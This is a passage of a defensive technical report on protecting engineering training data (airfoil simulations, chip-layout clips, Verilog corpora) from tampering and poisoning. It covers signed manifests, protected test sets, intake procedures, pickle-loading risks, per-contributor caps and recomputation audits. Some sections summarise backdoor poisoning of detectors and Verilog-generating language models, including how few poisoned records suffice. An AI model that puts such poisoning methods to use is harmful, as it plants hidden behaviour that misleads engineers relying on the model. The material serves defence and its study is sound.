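The user has to get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, such as the host institution's website or the paper that describes the dataset. Otherwise, someone who steals the upload password can post altered data with a matching key. For the same reason, the private key shouldn't be on the machine that stores the upload password.

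Competition hosts can sign a dataset with free tools. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. A host can sign with one command, using its own keys or certificates, or the Sigstore service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and has no long-term key to guard, but anyone who takes over that account can also sign.

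The table shows which alterations a signed manifest reveals to a user who checks it.

| Alteration | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A thief changes an airflow file on the platform | Yes |
| A thief changes the file and the manifest together | Yes, because the thief cannot sign the new manifest |
| Somebody swaps the answers of two records | Yes, if each row ties the answer to its record |
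| A mirror leaves out some records | Yes, because the manifest still lists them |
| A mirror offers an old signed version with a known error | No, unless the user compares version numbers |
| A university group publishes a converted copy | No, because conversion changes every fingerprint |
| The contractor falsifies a result before the host writes the manifest | No |
| The host knowingly signs false data | No, but the signature shows who vouched for the data |
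| A thief steals the private key | No |

A signed hash can show only that a dataset has not changed since it was signed, but descriptions of signing sometimes claim more. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that develops signed labels for digital content, says that a dataset's hash in such a label can show that no poisoning attack has modified the dataset. Liu and Liang add that signed records are no longer enough if an attacker has compromised whoever signs them or generates the metadata.

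A signature added at the end can't reveal earlier tampering. If the contractor instead signs each result as the solver finishes, the host can detect later changes by anyone else and trace a false result to its source. But someone has to repeat the simulation to find out that a result is false. A host with time for only one of these measures should therefore publish the generator so that others can repeat the simulations, although this won't expose clean-label poisoning.

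### Keeping the published version fixed

The host should deposit the signed files in an archive that gives each version a permanent address and doesn't let the owner overwrite it. Any correction then becomes a new version with its own manifest and signature. The old version should stay available, marked as withdrawn, so that people who trained on it can see what changed.

A public change log helps others compare versions of the dataset quickly. For each altered record, it should give the old and new fingerprints, the reason for the change, the date and the approver's name. A vague entry such as "minor fixes" could hide tampering.

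Users also need somewhere to report problems. The ML4CFD organisers offered an e-mail address, a channel on the chat service Discord, and public bug reports on GitHub. These are more than enough for ordinary errors, but someone who suspects tampering needs a private channel, since a public post would alert the culprit. The report should reach at least one person who did not help make the data.

The hardest part is warning people who have already downloaded the files. Competition hosts have an advantage because teams must register. ML4CFD used a mailing list to announce each phase, and a host could maintain such a list for years after the contest. To reach people who did not register, the host can keep a signed list of the fingerprints of withdrawn files at a fixed address, and the loading script can check it at each run. A company could also search its own storage for files with those fingerprints.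 This finds exact copies, even renamed ones, but not converted ones, so groups that publish converted versions should be on the mailing list.

### What the current standards record

The standards for describing datasets in machine-readable form were designed for different purposes. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest to what a competition host needs. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes how to list a dataset's files and columns and give the dataset a version number. Version 1.1 of the specification also describes how to record who or what produced the whole dataset, a single file or even a single value.

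Fingerprints are optional in Croissant, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. It advises against them for files that are still being updated, which makes those files an obvious target for an attacker. A competition host has no reason to include such files. Some examples in the specification contain fingerprints of 32 or 40 characters, although SHA-256 always produces 64. A host who copied one of these would cause a false alarm at every download, and users would soon learn to ignore the check.

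SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up a piece of software. They are more useful to a company that wants to record which datasets went into a product. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025) is the formal text of SPDX 3.0, which has a profile for datasets. The SPDX project has published version 3.1 only as a candidate for testing (SPDX, 2026). According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), the candidate updates the dataset profile and raises the number of possible relationships between items from 59 to 76. The newest CycloneDX edition to become a formal standard is Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which corresponds to version 1.7. FOSSA explains that this version lets authors state where each entry in the bill came from, such as a program or a person typing it in. CycloneDX announced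 version 2.0 for autumn 2026.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance (2026) on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials now includes the author's signature and a hash for each component. TechInformed reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations issued this baseline, and that it covers AI systems but creates no legal duty.

The Data Provenance Standards began at the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, and have since moved to the standards body OASIS. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public review until June 2026. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit lists the draft's eight areas, including source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and intended use. Several of these matter more for customer records than for simulated airflow data.

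| Standard | Version | What it records about a dataset | Best use for engineering data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | 1.1, January 2026 | Files, columns, version, origin, optional fingerprints | Describing a public dataset |
| SPDX dataset profile | 3.0, March 2025; 3.1 in testing | Name, version, sources, licence, how it is updated | Linking a dataset to a product |
| CycloneDX | 1.7, a formal standard since December 2025 | The dataset as one component, and where the entry came from | Linking a dataset to a product |
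| OpenSSF Model Signing | June 2025 | A fingerprint for each file and one signature over all | Revealing changes after release |
| Data Provenance Standards | Draft 1.0, May 2026 | Source, history, rights, privacy, intended use | Buying or licensing data |

With any of these, the host still has to write the manifest shown earlier. The OpenSSF format lists files, and support for custom fields was still planned in 2025, so it wouldn't by itself link an airfoil's shape to the right flow and air speed. A workable solution is to save the manifest as an ordinary table, add a Croissant description, and sign the whole folder.

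The signature needs to cover the Croissant description because loading programs use it to find the column that holds the answers and to join tables. An attacker who edited only the description could pair airfoils with the wrong flow fields. This is a particular concern where the platform writes its own description, which the host hasn't signed.

Platforms have made much more progress on describing datasets than on signing them. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and names Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML as examples of sites that embed it. It does not name Codabench, where ML4CFD ran. The count doesn't show how many descriptions contain fingerprints or provenance. A site can generate a description automatically from existing documentation, so if the documentation doesn't record who ran the solver, the description won't either.

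HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF signing specification, reports that Kaggle and NVIDIA's catalogue are adopting it, but for the models they host. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes support for datasets as a later extension. A host can probably use the signing tool on a folder of simulations today, since it only needs files to fingerprint, but shouldn't expect the platform to check the signature for users.

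### Keeping the test set in other hands

If somebody tampers with the hidden test set in the same way as the training set, the competition rewards the planted behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 200 layout clips, 20 of which are real hotspots that contain an attacker's trigger and are falsely labelled "non-hotspot". Two detectors each get 162 of the other 180 clips right. The clean detector correctly identifies 18 of the 20 triggered clips as hotspots, but the scoring program counts those 18 as errors, so it scores 164 out of 200, or 82%. The backdoored detector labels all 20 "non-hotspot" and scores 182, or 91%. The host would then recommend the backdoored detector to industry.

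To prevent this, the host should have people who cannot write to the training data make and store the test records, using their own accounts and solver installation. A separate test set without the trigger won't reveal a backdoor, but models will no longer score higher for having learned one. A small contest can get such a test set by asking another laboratory to run a few dozen simulations.

ML4CFD had part of this arrangement. Its two announced test sets, of 200 and 496 simulations, came from published parts of AirfRANS, so any team could have looked up the answers. For the final ranking, the organisers planned to retrain the entries on their own servers and test them on a private set. However, one of the two listed data providers was also one of the six evaluators. This is normal for a small academic contest, and there is no sign that anyone misused the position, but outsiders cannot confirm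 that nobody did.

Hashing can also show that nobody changed the test answers during the contest to favour a team. The host publishes the fingerprint of the hidden test set before the contest opens and releases the set itself afterwards, so anyone can check that the two match. The hashed file should include a long random number. Without it, a team that guessed which public simulations were in the set could confirm the guess by computing the fingerprint. A company can use the same method to prove later that the confidential settings it placed in escrow are the ones it had at the start.

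### Rules on outside data

A team that trains on outside data uses records the host has never checked. Yagoubi and colleagues list ML4CFD rules that limit each team to ten submissions a day and require prize-winners to release their code, but none that covers outside data. A team that added 100 simulations of its own would have nearly doubled the training set.

A sensible rule would require each team to declare every outside dataset, pretrained model and "cleaned" copy of the official data it used, with the source, version and file hash of each, and to submit the files themselves. The host should publish this list with the results, so that a company that wants to adopt the winning method can see whose data was used to build it.

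Retraining every entry on the host's servers makes undeclared data harder to use, but a program can itself contain data, as the PetFinder winners' entry did. The host should therefore cut off network access during retraining and ask about any large file that comes with the code. It can also retrain the leading entries without the declared extra data. A large drop in score would show which records to check before anyone relies on the model, though it would not prove that the extra data were bad.

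A complete ban on outside data would be simpler to enforce and fairer to teams without a supply of simulations. But companies do combine public and private data, so they would learn less from a contest with a ban about how a method would work for them. For a training set as small as ML4CFD's, separate rankings with and without outside data would probably be the better compromise.

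## Bringing a public dataset into a company and guarding the internal one

A signed manifest protects a company only if somebody checks it before training begins. An engineer in a hurry may download a dataset and start training the same afternoon without checking the manifest, so the company needs a fixed intake procedure for outside data. Its own archive needs different controls, because a dishonest employee can submit records under a valid name and perhaps with correct labels.

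### Seven steps for a public dataset

Suppose an engineer wants to train a surrogate model on the university group's converted copy from the invented airfoil competition.

1. Find the original source. The engineer follows the copy back to whoever ran the simulations, starting from the paper or the host's own website. The step has failed if the trail ends at a mirror, or if the copy and the original have different numbers of records. In that case the engineer should take the original and repeat the conversion, or do without the dataset.
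2. Check the signature and the fingerprints, row by row. Any mismatched, missing or extra file counts as a failure. One fresh download is reasonable, since a broken transfer also changes a fingerprint. If the mismatch remains, keep the file as evidence, don't train on it, and tell the host privately.
3. Open the files on an isolated machine that has no network connection and no company passwords, with the loader set to refuse anything that contains code. Failure shows as a loading error, an attempt to reach the network, or an archive that tries to unpack files outside its own folder. Delete the machine afterwards.
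4. Convert the records to a plain format, which can hold numbers and text but no programs. Only the converted files leave the isolated machine. If the record count changes, or the drag calculated before and after differs by more than rounding, the conversion is wrong. A plain format gets rid of hidden programs but not of false drag values.
5. Pin the version. The company stores a read-only copy, and training scripts refer to it by fingerprint and never by "latest". A script that contacts the hosting platform during training has not been pinned properly. Stop the run and compare the files it used with the stored ones.
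6. Record every model trained on the data, including later models built from those models. To test the register, pick a model in daily use and ask which datasets went into it. If nobody can say, the company should treat the model as one of unknown origin until somebody reconstructs the list or retrains it.
7. Assign an owner, a named employee who receives the host's warnings and can withdraw the dataset. This step usually fails quietly, when the owner changes jobs and the warnings go to a dead mailbox. A deputy and a yearly check of the list should prevent that.

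Several of these steps appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises users to check hashes at download and discard whatever fails, to sign a dataset when it comes in, and to abort training if the stored database later fails its certificate check. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A vendor might agree, but a university that gives away airfoil data probably won't. Such a certificate would also cover only the compromises somebody has already found.

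The register in step 6 needs its own tool, or at least its own table. Ordinary software scanners look for vulnerable code and cannot check for vulnerable data, according to Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025). The security company built Datasig to make compact fingerprints of training sets, so users can compare datasets without having the data. This could help when a supplier won't share its training records but will provide a fingerprint of them.

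### When the publisher gives no fingerprints

The engineer should first ask the publisher for fingerprints of the files, by e-mail or telephone rather than through the download page. If nobody answers, the engineer can look for another laboratory that downloaded the files years ago and ask it to compute fingerprints from its copy. If those match the fingerprints of the engineer's copy, nobody changed the files between the two downloads.

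Some platforms compute fingerprints themselves. These reveal a damaged download, but not a file that a thief uploaded with the host's password.

If all this fails, the company can compute and sign its own fingerprints on the day of intake, which at least protects the data from then on. The intake record should state that nobody has verified the data's origin. The company can partly make up for the missing verification by recomputing more of the records than usual. Outsiders can't recompute the records in ICCAD 2012, so it seems wisest to use a dataset like that for comparing methods and keep it out of models that help design real products.

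### Files that run code

Opening a dataset can run malicious code on the computer, even if the records are safe to train a model on. The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out while loading the file, so whoever wrote the file can make the reader's computer run any program.

NVIDIA's security team studied about 3.5 million code files that people ran on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023, and found over 45,000 places where the code loaded pickle files through the libraries pandas, joblib and NumPy. Even if each was in a different file, that is only 1.3% of the files, though the figure leaves out other ways of loading pickle files. One user had written a loop that opened file after file from a folder with NumPy's protection against pickled objects switched off. The user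 must have done this on purpose, because NumPy has refused to load such objects by default since 2019.

The risk to competitors was lower than that number makes it look. Many were presumably loading files they had saved themselves, and the team found no case of loading from a source that an attacker could easily hijack. The code also ran on Kaggle's temporary machines, not on the competitors' own computers. A company that copies a prize-winning notebook loses that protection, because the same line of code now runs on a machine with access to real designs. Defaults have improved since the study, and PyTorch, another popular library, stopped loading arbitrary objects by default in 2025, but these defaults don't protect users who change them.

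Ordinary arrays of numbers load in NumPy without pickle, so simulation data rarely need the setting that allows it. An engineer may be tempted to change that setting when a file fails to load, because it appears in the error message. If a file of pressures does need pickle, the engineer should ask the publisher for a version without it. If there is none, the file can go through steps 3 and 4 once, so that nobody else in the company has to open the original.

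A host's loading script is useful for checking the manifest, but it is third-party code, so the company should either run it on the isolated machine or write its own check, which takes a few lines of code for a table of fingerprints.

### Guarding the internal archive

Every record in the internal archive needs a named author, which rules out shared team accounts. If a program adds records automatically, the entry should name the person responsible for the program. If nobody remembers who wrote an old record, its author should be marked "unknown", which is more useful to a later investigator than a guess. NSA and its partners also want the person who makes each revision to sign it, which stops an administrator from adding a record in somebody else's name.

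The history should be append-only, meaning that nobody can overwrite or delete an entry and every correction becomes a new entry. The agencies would apply this even to lasting routine changes such as cropping or flipping an image. One way to make old entries hard to alter is to chain them:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the newest entry, $H$ the hash function and $h_{t-1}$ the code computed after the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes every code after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recompute all of them, so somebody outside the archive team should receive the latest code every night.

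A second person should review each addition, and the contributor should not choose the reviewer. Suppose one of 20 possible reviewers is the contributor's accomplice. A contributor who chooses the reviewer can pick the accomplice every time. If the company instead assigns a reviewer to each batch at random, the chance that the accomplice reviews all three of the contributor's batches is $(1/20)^3$, or 1 in 8,000.

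Even an honest reviewer can miss poisoned clips. In the hotspot attack, every poisoned clip had a correct label and an ordinary-looking metal shape, so a reviewer who checked the clips one by one would probably have approved them all. The agencies acknowledge that subtle edits are hard to catch when they look valid to a human reviewer. It is better to review the batch as a whole and ask why a designer is adding 3,000 harmless clips in one week, and whether the clips have anything in common.

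People who add data should not approve the models trained on that data. In the invented chip company, designers need to supply clips, but they don't need to choose which clips are used for training, see the test clips or decide whether a new detector is good enough. The engineer who trains the detector needs to read the archive but not write to it. A team of three or four can't separate all these roles, but it can at least ensure that nobody can both add records and release a model trained on them.

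Conversion scripts need at least as much care as records. Someone other than the author should approve each change, and an automated account should run the approved version so that nobody runs a private variant from a laptop. Converting a few reference files with known correct outputs will reveal accidental damage. A malicious script could detect those files and convert them correctly, so the company should also convert a random selection with a second program by a different author and compare the results. It can also easily check that every shape still has the flow and air speed listed in its manifest row.

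### What a 2% cap prevents

A company can also limit how much of the training set comes from any one person. If the cap is $c$, then $k$ colluding contributors can supply at most $kc$ of the records, so a poisoned fraction $p$ takes at least

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{p}{c} \right\rceil$$

people, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies a 2% cap to the experiments on chip layouts, Verilog code and simulated flows described earlier.

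| Result in the experiment | Poisoned fraction | Fewest contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot detector begins to pass marked defects | 0.1–0.3% | 1 |
| Verilog backdoors work 46% of the time on average | 1% | 1 |
| Hotspot backdoor works nearly every time | 2.9% | 2 |
| Flow model switches to the wrong parameter (advection-diffusion) | 5% | 3 |
| Verilog backdoors work 97% of the time on average | 10% | 5 |
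| Flow model switches to the wrong viscosity (two-dimensional flow) | 20% | 10 |

The cap makes the attacks at the bottom of the table much harder to organise, but it does not stop a single dishonest designer. In the hotspot experiment, a designer with a 2% allowance could have added about 3,600 poisoned clips, at least six times the number at which the detector began to fail. Two colluding designers could have added enough for the backdoor to work nearly always.

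The two flow-model rows are also too optimistic, because that attack re-pairs existing records. An administrator who can edit the index is best placed to carry it out and doesn't have to contribute anything, so the cap doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to the author of a conversion script either.

A cap on each contributor's share of the whole archive leaves small groups of records exposed. Suppose the cap lets a contributor supply 20 of an archive's 1,000 airfoils. If only 40 of the airfoils are thick, that contributor could supply half of the thick examples the model learns from. According to AI 100-2, a survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), an attack on one subgroup needs poisoned records in proportion to the size of that subgroup, not of the whole dataset. The company should therefore also apply the cap within each family of similar designs,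 although the smallest families may have only one or two contributors.

Many companies can't use a 2% cap, because it requires at least 50 contributors. Twelve designers who contribute equally each supply 8.3%. For a set of 103 simulations, the size of ML4CFD's, the cap would allow two records per person, so the set would need 52 people. A small team could set the cap at twice an equal share, about 17% for twelve designers. That would stop one person from dominating the archive but would offer little protection against a backdoor.

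The company should count people rather than accounts, since someone with three accounts could otherwise supply 6%. It should calculate each person's share from the final list of training records, because selecting a subset can raise that share.

A percentage cap on each person's contributions may be the wrong limit for language models, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier. Two percent of VerilogDB's 20,392 samples is 407, and two percent of OpenRTLSet's 131,000 modules is more than 2,600. If the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, a percentage cap gets weaker as the archive grows, and the company would need a fixed maximum per person.

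NIST reports that statistical screening works better when the attacker controls a large part of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy. A cap that keeps an attacker below 2% therefore limits the damage but also makes the attacker harder to find.

### Official advice

None of the main official documents on data poisoning binds a private chip or aircraft company. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA says that defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the joint guidance from May of that year. NIST describes AI 100-2 as "voluntary guidance". A customer such as a defence ministry can still make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

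The joint guidance is the most practical of these documents, and its advice on signing, logging and access fits engineering archives well. The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, provided these are few, but the 250-document result makes this doubtful for language models. They say that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be ordinary drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. However, an insider who adds a few false records every month would cause a slow change, and a good backdoor would cause neither kind of change. The agencies admit that filtering out bad data for very large models is "a best-effort endeavor".

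NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends access controls, data checks and records of origin to reduce some of the risk. It notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Its real-world examples of poisoning are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-checking service, all of which kept learning from whatever strangers submitted. A company that retrains every month on whatever its designers have uploaded does something similar, although it retrains more slowly and knows the people supplying the data.

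MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit organisation MITRE keeps up to date. It rates each technique as realized (attackers have used it in a real incident), demonstrated (it has worked in a realistic test) or feasible (it has worked in research). These are the relevant entries in the July 2026 release:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Rating |
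|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 | Manipulates training data | Realized |
| AML.T0010.002 | Gets in through the victim's data supply, with poisoned records or ordinary malware | Realized |
| AML.T0115.000 | Publishes a poisoned dataset | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0011.000 | Gets a victim to load an unsafe file | Realized |
| AML.T0112.001 | Takes over a whole system through code hidden in a model or dataset | Feasible |

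The ratings cover AI of every kind, so "realized" doesn't mean anyone has poisoned engineering data. MITRE also lists countermeasures, including limiting training data access to approved users (AML.M0005), using checksums for all files (AML.M0014), scanning pickle files for unsafe calls (AML.M0016) and keeping a full history of each dataset (AML.M0025). The numbering changes between releases, so a company policy that cites ATLAS should name the release. A sister MITRE database still lists *Publish Poisoned Datasets* as AML.T0019.

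The countermeasures in all three documents are sensible, but there is hardly any evidence of how well the organisational ones work. The agencies give no figures for how much a second reviewer, a signed log or a supplier's certificate reduces poisoning. Restricting write access hardly needs an experiment, since it directly stops people without access from changing the data. Evidence matters a great deal for review, and a company could collect it by having a trusted colleague slip harmless, marked test records into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

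### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attempts to manipulate their training data). Article 10 requires the providers of these systems to keep track of where the data came from.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products under the safety laws in section A of Annex I.

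Most design tools probably fall into neither group. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the Annex III fields, and product design is not among them. The second group covers only AI systems that are themselves regulated products or safety components of such products. A surrogate model that helps an engineer compare wings does not become part of the aircraft, nor does a hotspot detector become part of the chip. This is an interpretation of the text, however, and a regulator might define "safety component" more broadly.

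Aircraft and machines have their own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also amended the civil aviation law and moved the machinery law from section A to section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The move was meant to regulate AI in machines through the machinery rules instead of two overlapping laws.

A model can become high-risk if the company puts it to a new use. Using a surrogate model of a heat exchanger to design the exchanger would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but the same model could come under Annex III if a power company ran it live as a safety component in electricity supply.

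The duty would then fall on the model's provider, not the dataset's host. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever they are based. A competition host that publishes only simulations supplies no AI system. But a provider with a high-risk model trained on those simulations would have to explain where they came from and what it had done about poisoning, and would struggle to do so without the host's records and its own intake register.

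## Recomputing a sample of the records

Signatures, intake checks and named contributors show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its answer was right. If the data is simulated, a reviewer can check the answer by rerunning the program that produced it. Reviewers can judge whether text scraped from the web, such as a forum post, looks sensible, but they can't recompute it.

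In a recomputation audit, the auditor draws records at random from the final training list, runs the reference solver with each record's declared settings, and compares the result with the stored answer. The auditor should pick the random seed only after the host has signed the manifest, so nobody can know in advance which records the auditor will test.

The closest published example comes from chemistry. In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (2025), Kuryla, Berger and colleagues recomputed the forces on atoms in 1,000 random configurations from each of four public molecular datasets, which researchers use to train surrogate models. The best models have errors of about 10 meV/Å, so errors in the data should ideally be 1 meV/Å or less. The typical discrepancy was 1.7 meV/Å in SPICE, 4.8 in AIMNet2, 26.9 in Transition1x and 33.2 in part of ANI-1x. The main causes they identified were an approximation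 in older versions of one solver and numerical grids that were too coarse. The errors were unintentional, but researchers had already trained a published model on the least accurate data.

### How many records to rerun

If a fraction $p$ of a very large dataset is bad, one random draw misses the bad records with probability $1-p$, and $m$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^m$. The chance of drawing at least one bad record is therefore

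$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 299 reruns if 1% of the records are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

In a small dataset every rerun noticeably shrinks the pool that remains. Suppose five of 103 records are bad and the auditor reruns 30. The audit fails only if all five are among the 73 records left over, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\frac{73}{103}\cdot\frac{72}{102}\cdot\frac{71}{101}\cdot\frac{70}{100}\cdot\frac{69}{99}\approx 83\%.$$

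In general, with $B$ bad records among $N$, the chance is $1-\binom{N-B}{m}/\binom{N}{m}$.

| Records in the dataset | Bad records | Reruns for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1% | 299 |
| Very many | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 103 | 5 | 46 |
| 103 | 1 | 98 |

Recomputing a sample is practical for airfoils. Bonnet and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per simulation on 16 processor cores, so 57 reruns would take about a day and 258 about four and a half days. Rerunning all 103 training records of ML4CFD would take about 43 hours. For a set that small, rerunning everything makes more sense than accepting a 17% chance that a sample misses all five bad records.

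Finer simulations take more computing time. Saydam and Akgün (2026), in *A multi-fidelity dataset of two-dimensional steady laminar channel flow around obstacles*, solved 4,500 flows on several meshes. Their finest runs averaged about 7.5 core-hours each, so repeating 299 of them would occupy a 32-core computer for about three days. A run on a mesh with cells four times as wide typically took under two minutes, and its drag was within 1.25% of the fine result in nine cases out of ten. An auditor could therefore rerun every record on the coarse mesh to look for gross falsification, and rerun only a random sample on the finest mesh. If each full simulation takes thousands of processor hours, coarse reruns may be the only practical option. Ten full reruns would have less than a 10% chance of finding a bad record if 1% of the records were bad.

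If an auditor reruns 299 records and finds no bad ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are bad. An archive of a million records could still contain almost 10,000 bad ones.

A record that can't be recomputed should count as a failure until someone explains why, because an attacker could make false records hard to check. In *ORCHID* (2026), a project that compiles materials data, human reviewers had checked only 210 of the 300 sampled records. The sampling formulas apply to those 210 only if the other 90 were left unchecked for reasons unrelated to their quality.

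### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions can matter. If a machine kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4 would give 100, but adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different answers (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). Even two runs on the same graphics processor can differ, because its parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order (*A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code*, 2025).

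These differences usually stay tiny in a steady flow, but in an unsteady one they can grow until the flow itself changes. Mesnard and Barba (2016), in *Reproducible and replicable CFD*, spent three years trying to repeat their own group's simulations of air flowing past a gliding snake. Two other research codes gave average forces within 3% to 5% of the original. Their own rewritten program used the same method as the original but did not reproduce the main finding, a jump in lift at one angle. Moving the snake by less than the width of one mesh cell changed the average lift. For unsteady flows, an auditor should compare averages and repeat a few runs with slightly altered inputs to see how much the results vary naturally.

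Software versions can matter even more. Most or all of the 33.2 discrepancy in ANI-1x came from the old solver version and its coarser grids. When Kuryla and colleagues ran the same sample with an old version, the results differed from the new ones by the same amount. An auditor who wants to find out whether somebody altered a record should use the original version, because recomputing with a newer one tests whether the original result was accurate.

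Small differences in default values can also cause false alarms. The AirfRANS documentation refers users to OpenFOAM v2112 and the simulation scripts, but the dataset was made with an air viscosity of 1.56 × 10⁻⁵, and the current tool computes about 1.55 × 10⁻⁵. At the same air speed, this shifts the Reynolds number by about 0.6%, which might lead an auditor who didn't know about the difference to suspect the whole dataset.

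Outsiders can't recompute some data at all. The settings behind the ICCAD 2012 labels are unavailable, and *PLAID* withholds some details of its simulations so that nobody can rebuild the solvers and compute the benchmark's answers. This is a reasonable precaution during a contest, but the host could publish the details afterwards. Even a full list of settings may not be enough. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), which recomputed published properties of materials, notes that papers almost never include the final positions of the atoms.

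### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance is the largest difference the auditor will accept between a stored answer and a rerun. It should depend on what has changed between the two runs. Saydam and Akgün measured several cases:

| What differed between the runs | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three cases, coarser meshes) | None |
| Starting point of the calculation, finest mesh | At most 0.15% in any flow quantity |
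| Cells four times as wide | 0.76% in drag, typically |
| A much looser stopping rule, finest mesh, starting from rest | About 0.5% in drag and 33% in the length of the backflow, typically |

If the auditor has the original software and settings, a tolerance of a few tenths of a percent is realistic for a steady flow. The last row also shows why the auditor should compare more than the drag. A contractor who stopped each simulation after a tenth of the normal number of steps would save a lot of money, and the resulting errors would be much easier to see in the backflow than in the drag.

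The auditor should test the setup on records with known answers before concluding that the data are wrong. *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations with a Search Pipeline* (2026) describes such a test of a program that arranges electric charges on a sphere. Comparing the program's scores for three known arrangements with the official scores revealed a small error introduced by the compiler. The corrected program later helped find two entries in a public database whose calculations had stopped too early.

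A tolerance rule that looks strict can be very loose for difficult records. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written solvers, normally sets the tolerance at ten times the difference between a coarser and a finer reference solution. The median tolerance is 0.23%, but in the hardest case it reaches 49%. An audit needs an upper limit on the tolerance, and records that can't meet it should go on a separate list. The tolerance also can't be smaller than the error of the rerun itself. *PINNeval* (2026) found that widely used reference solutions for two standard equations were accurate only to about one part in 100,000, which is too coarse to judge the newest models, and recomputed those solutions.

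The decision that engineers face also limits how large the tolerance can be. A 1% tolerance is of little use for choosing between airfoils whose drag differs by 0.5%. *Shared Physics Responses Recover Hidden Rankings in Neural Operator Libraries* (2026) offers a workable rule, although it ranks models rather than designs. It treats two candidates as unresolved if the gap between them is no larger than the sum of the changes that a finer mesh makes to each.

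An attacker who knows the tolerance can hide a bias inside it. Suppose, as an invented example, that reruns of correct records scatter around the stored drag with a standard deviation of 0.4%, the tolerance is 1%, and an attacker has lowered the stored drag of every thick airfoil by 0.8%. About 69% of the false records would pass. If a rerun detects a bad record only with probability $d$, the sampling formula becomes $1-(1-pd)^m$. With $d = 0.31$ and 1% bad records, the auditor needs about 970 reruns instead of 299.

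Averaging over 25 thick airfoils reduces the random scatter to $0.4\%/\sqrt{25} = 0.08\%$, a tenth of the bias. The auditor should compare that average with the average for the other airfoils rather than with zero, since a cause other than tampering, such as the viscosity setting, can shift all the results. But if the attacker altered only two records, averaging helps little, and both would pass nearly half the time even if the auditor reran them.

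### Choosing which records to rerun

A purely random sample is the right choice for estimating how much of a dataset is bad, but a poor way to find a small problem in a known place.

Sampling by contributor makes sense when the main worry is an insider. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 records, 20 from each of 50 people, and one person falsified all 20 of theirs. Rerunning one record per person is certain to select a falsified record, while rerunning 50 drawn from the whole archive would do so about 64% of the time. If that person falsified only 10 records, the chances are 50% and about 40%, a smaller advantage but still worth having.

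When a design depends on a few similar records, it is better to choose reruns from those records than at random from the whole dataset. If only ten of 103 airfoils are about as thick as the one a designer wants, rerunning all ten takes just over four hours and will include every false record among them. If two of the ten are false, 30 reruns chosen at random from all 103 have only an even chance of including at least one of the two.

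Before an expensive or irreversible decision, the auditor should recompute the records that influence it most. An engineer can find these by leaving out one group of records at a time, retraining the surrogate model, and checking whether the preferred design changes. This is practical for small datasets, but retraining a large model dozens of times may take more computation than recomputing the records.

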